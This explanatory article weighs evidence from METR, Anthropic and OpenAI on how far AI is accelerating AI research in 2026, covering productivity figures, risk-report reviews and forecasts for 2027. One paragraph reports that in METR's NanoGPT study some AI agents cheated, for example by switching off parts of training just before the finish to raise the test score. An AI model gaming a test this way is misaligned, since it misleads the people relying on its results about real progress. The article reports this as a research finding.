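Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its research rose during 2026. *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026) reports that in August the company said AI made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe AI had doubled its speed. Mowshowitz reports that the technical document released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. A similar document for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7 times.

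METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, known in the study as Models 2, 3 and 4. Their training ended in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress was at the old rate before and after it. The unreleased models make that much harder to argue because they continue the faster trend. But they are few and all recent, so they can't show how long that trend will last.

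Delaying releases doesn't hide an acceleration for long unless the delay keeps growing. If a company always releases its models six months after finishing them, the public record shows the same curve six months late. If Anthropic's acceleration is real and the company keeps releasing its best models, the public index should show it in 2027.

Anthropic's August statement and METR's result also contradict each other less than they seem to. METR's main figure compares the present rate of progress with the past rate, whereas Anthropic compared research with AI to research without it. Suppose the growth rate has doubled and AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the increase. Without AI, growth would be 1.2 times the old rate, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is still less than double.

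METR disagreed with Anthropic about how to describe the situation in August. KSL quotes its view that the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. In May, a review by METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic report for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it, a criticism the later findings support.

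### The companies' figures on automated research

Other internal figures are more dramatic but are weaker evidence of the pace of progress. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because line counts measure quantity, not quality. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that even so, the increase implied AI had more than doubled researchers' effective output. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

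Anthropic's employees gave a far higher estimate. In informal polls, those using its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought, and because one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

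Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, which shows how much the wording of a question matters. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

If Anthropic's employees were 12 times as productive while AI made overall progress only about 1.7 times as fast, something else would have to offset most of the gain. Possible causes include waiting for experiments and the growing difficulty of research. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about them several times and wasn't confident. Even if METR is right, existing bottlenecks could still slow progress considerably.

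In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind this figure. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. But a share can't exceed 100 per cent, so its growth must level off. If AI takes over the easiest work first, the last tenth could take longer to hand over than the rest.

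OpenAI makes similar claims. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

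AI agents working alone had much less impressive results in another METR study, which tested whether they could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people have repeatedly found ways to train faster. The Decoder reports that METR estimated one could spend a few thousand dollars at most on an agent before paying people became a cheaper way to get the same improvement. Human effort on the project so far is worth about $250,000. Most of the agents' changes only adjusted settings. Some were cheats, such as switching off parts of the training just before the finish, which improved the test result but would be useless in practice.

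That study included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but not the stronger models that followed them, so it can't show what Anthropic's internal models do. It also doesn't contradict the Anthropic study, since an assistant can save a researcher a lot of time even if it can't make much progress alone.

### What the next year's data would have to show

Each view implies a different future score on the public index. If the best score keeps rising by 14 points a year, it will be about 181 in September 2027. If the whole field has sped up as much as Anthropic seems to have, it will be about 194. If the rate itself keeps rising, the score should be higher still, with larger gains in the second half of the year than in the first. The 13-point gap between the first two forecasts is well outside the error in a single score, although Epoch will need harder tests to measure systems at that level.

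Anthropic's internal index would provide a more direct test. If the acceleration was a temporary burst, growth should fall back towards its rate before October 2025. If a lasting change of method caused it, growth should stay at about 1.9 times the old rate. If the futurists' feedback loop is operating, the ratio should keep climbing, perhaps to three or four by late 2027. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. It would be most useful if it gave the same measurement at regular intervals and dated released and unreleased models in the same way.

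Knowing the generation time would help to distinguish a higher rate of progress from a stronger feedback loop. Three of Anthropic's models finished training between July and October 2026, but a company can train several models at once, so each generation didn't necessarily take about six weeks. If the generation time shrinks during 2027 and the gains don't, the case for a rate that keeps rising will be much stronger.

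Tests on messier work would show whether the acceleration extends beyond problems with easily checked answers. METR could repeat the NanoGPT experiment with the newest models, or ask AI systems to choose a research question and defend the result to experts. If scores on the index kept accelerating while performance on the messier work improved at its old pace, the acceleration would be limited to a particular kind of task.

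Changes in computing and company policy will complicate all these comparisons. If companies expand their computing much faster in 2027, a higher rate of progress won't show that AI caused the increase. A lower rate will be equally hard to interpret if companies deliberately slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down in September 2026, while METR was still collecting its data.
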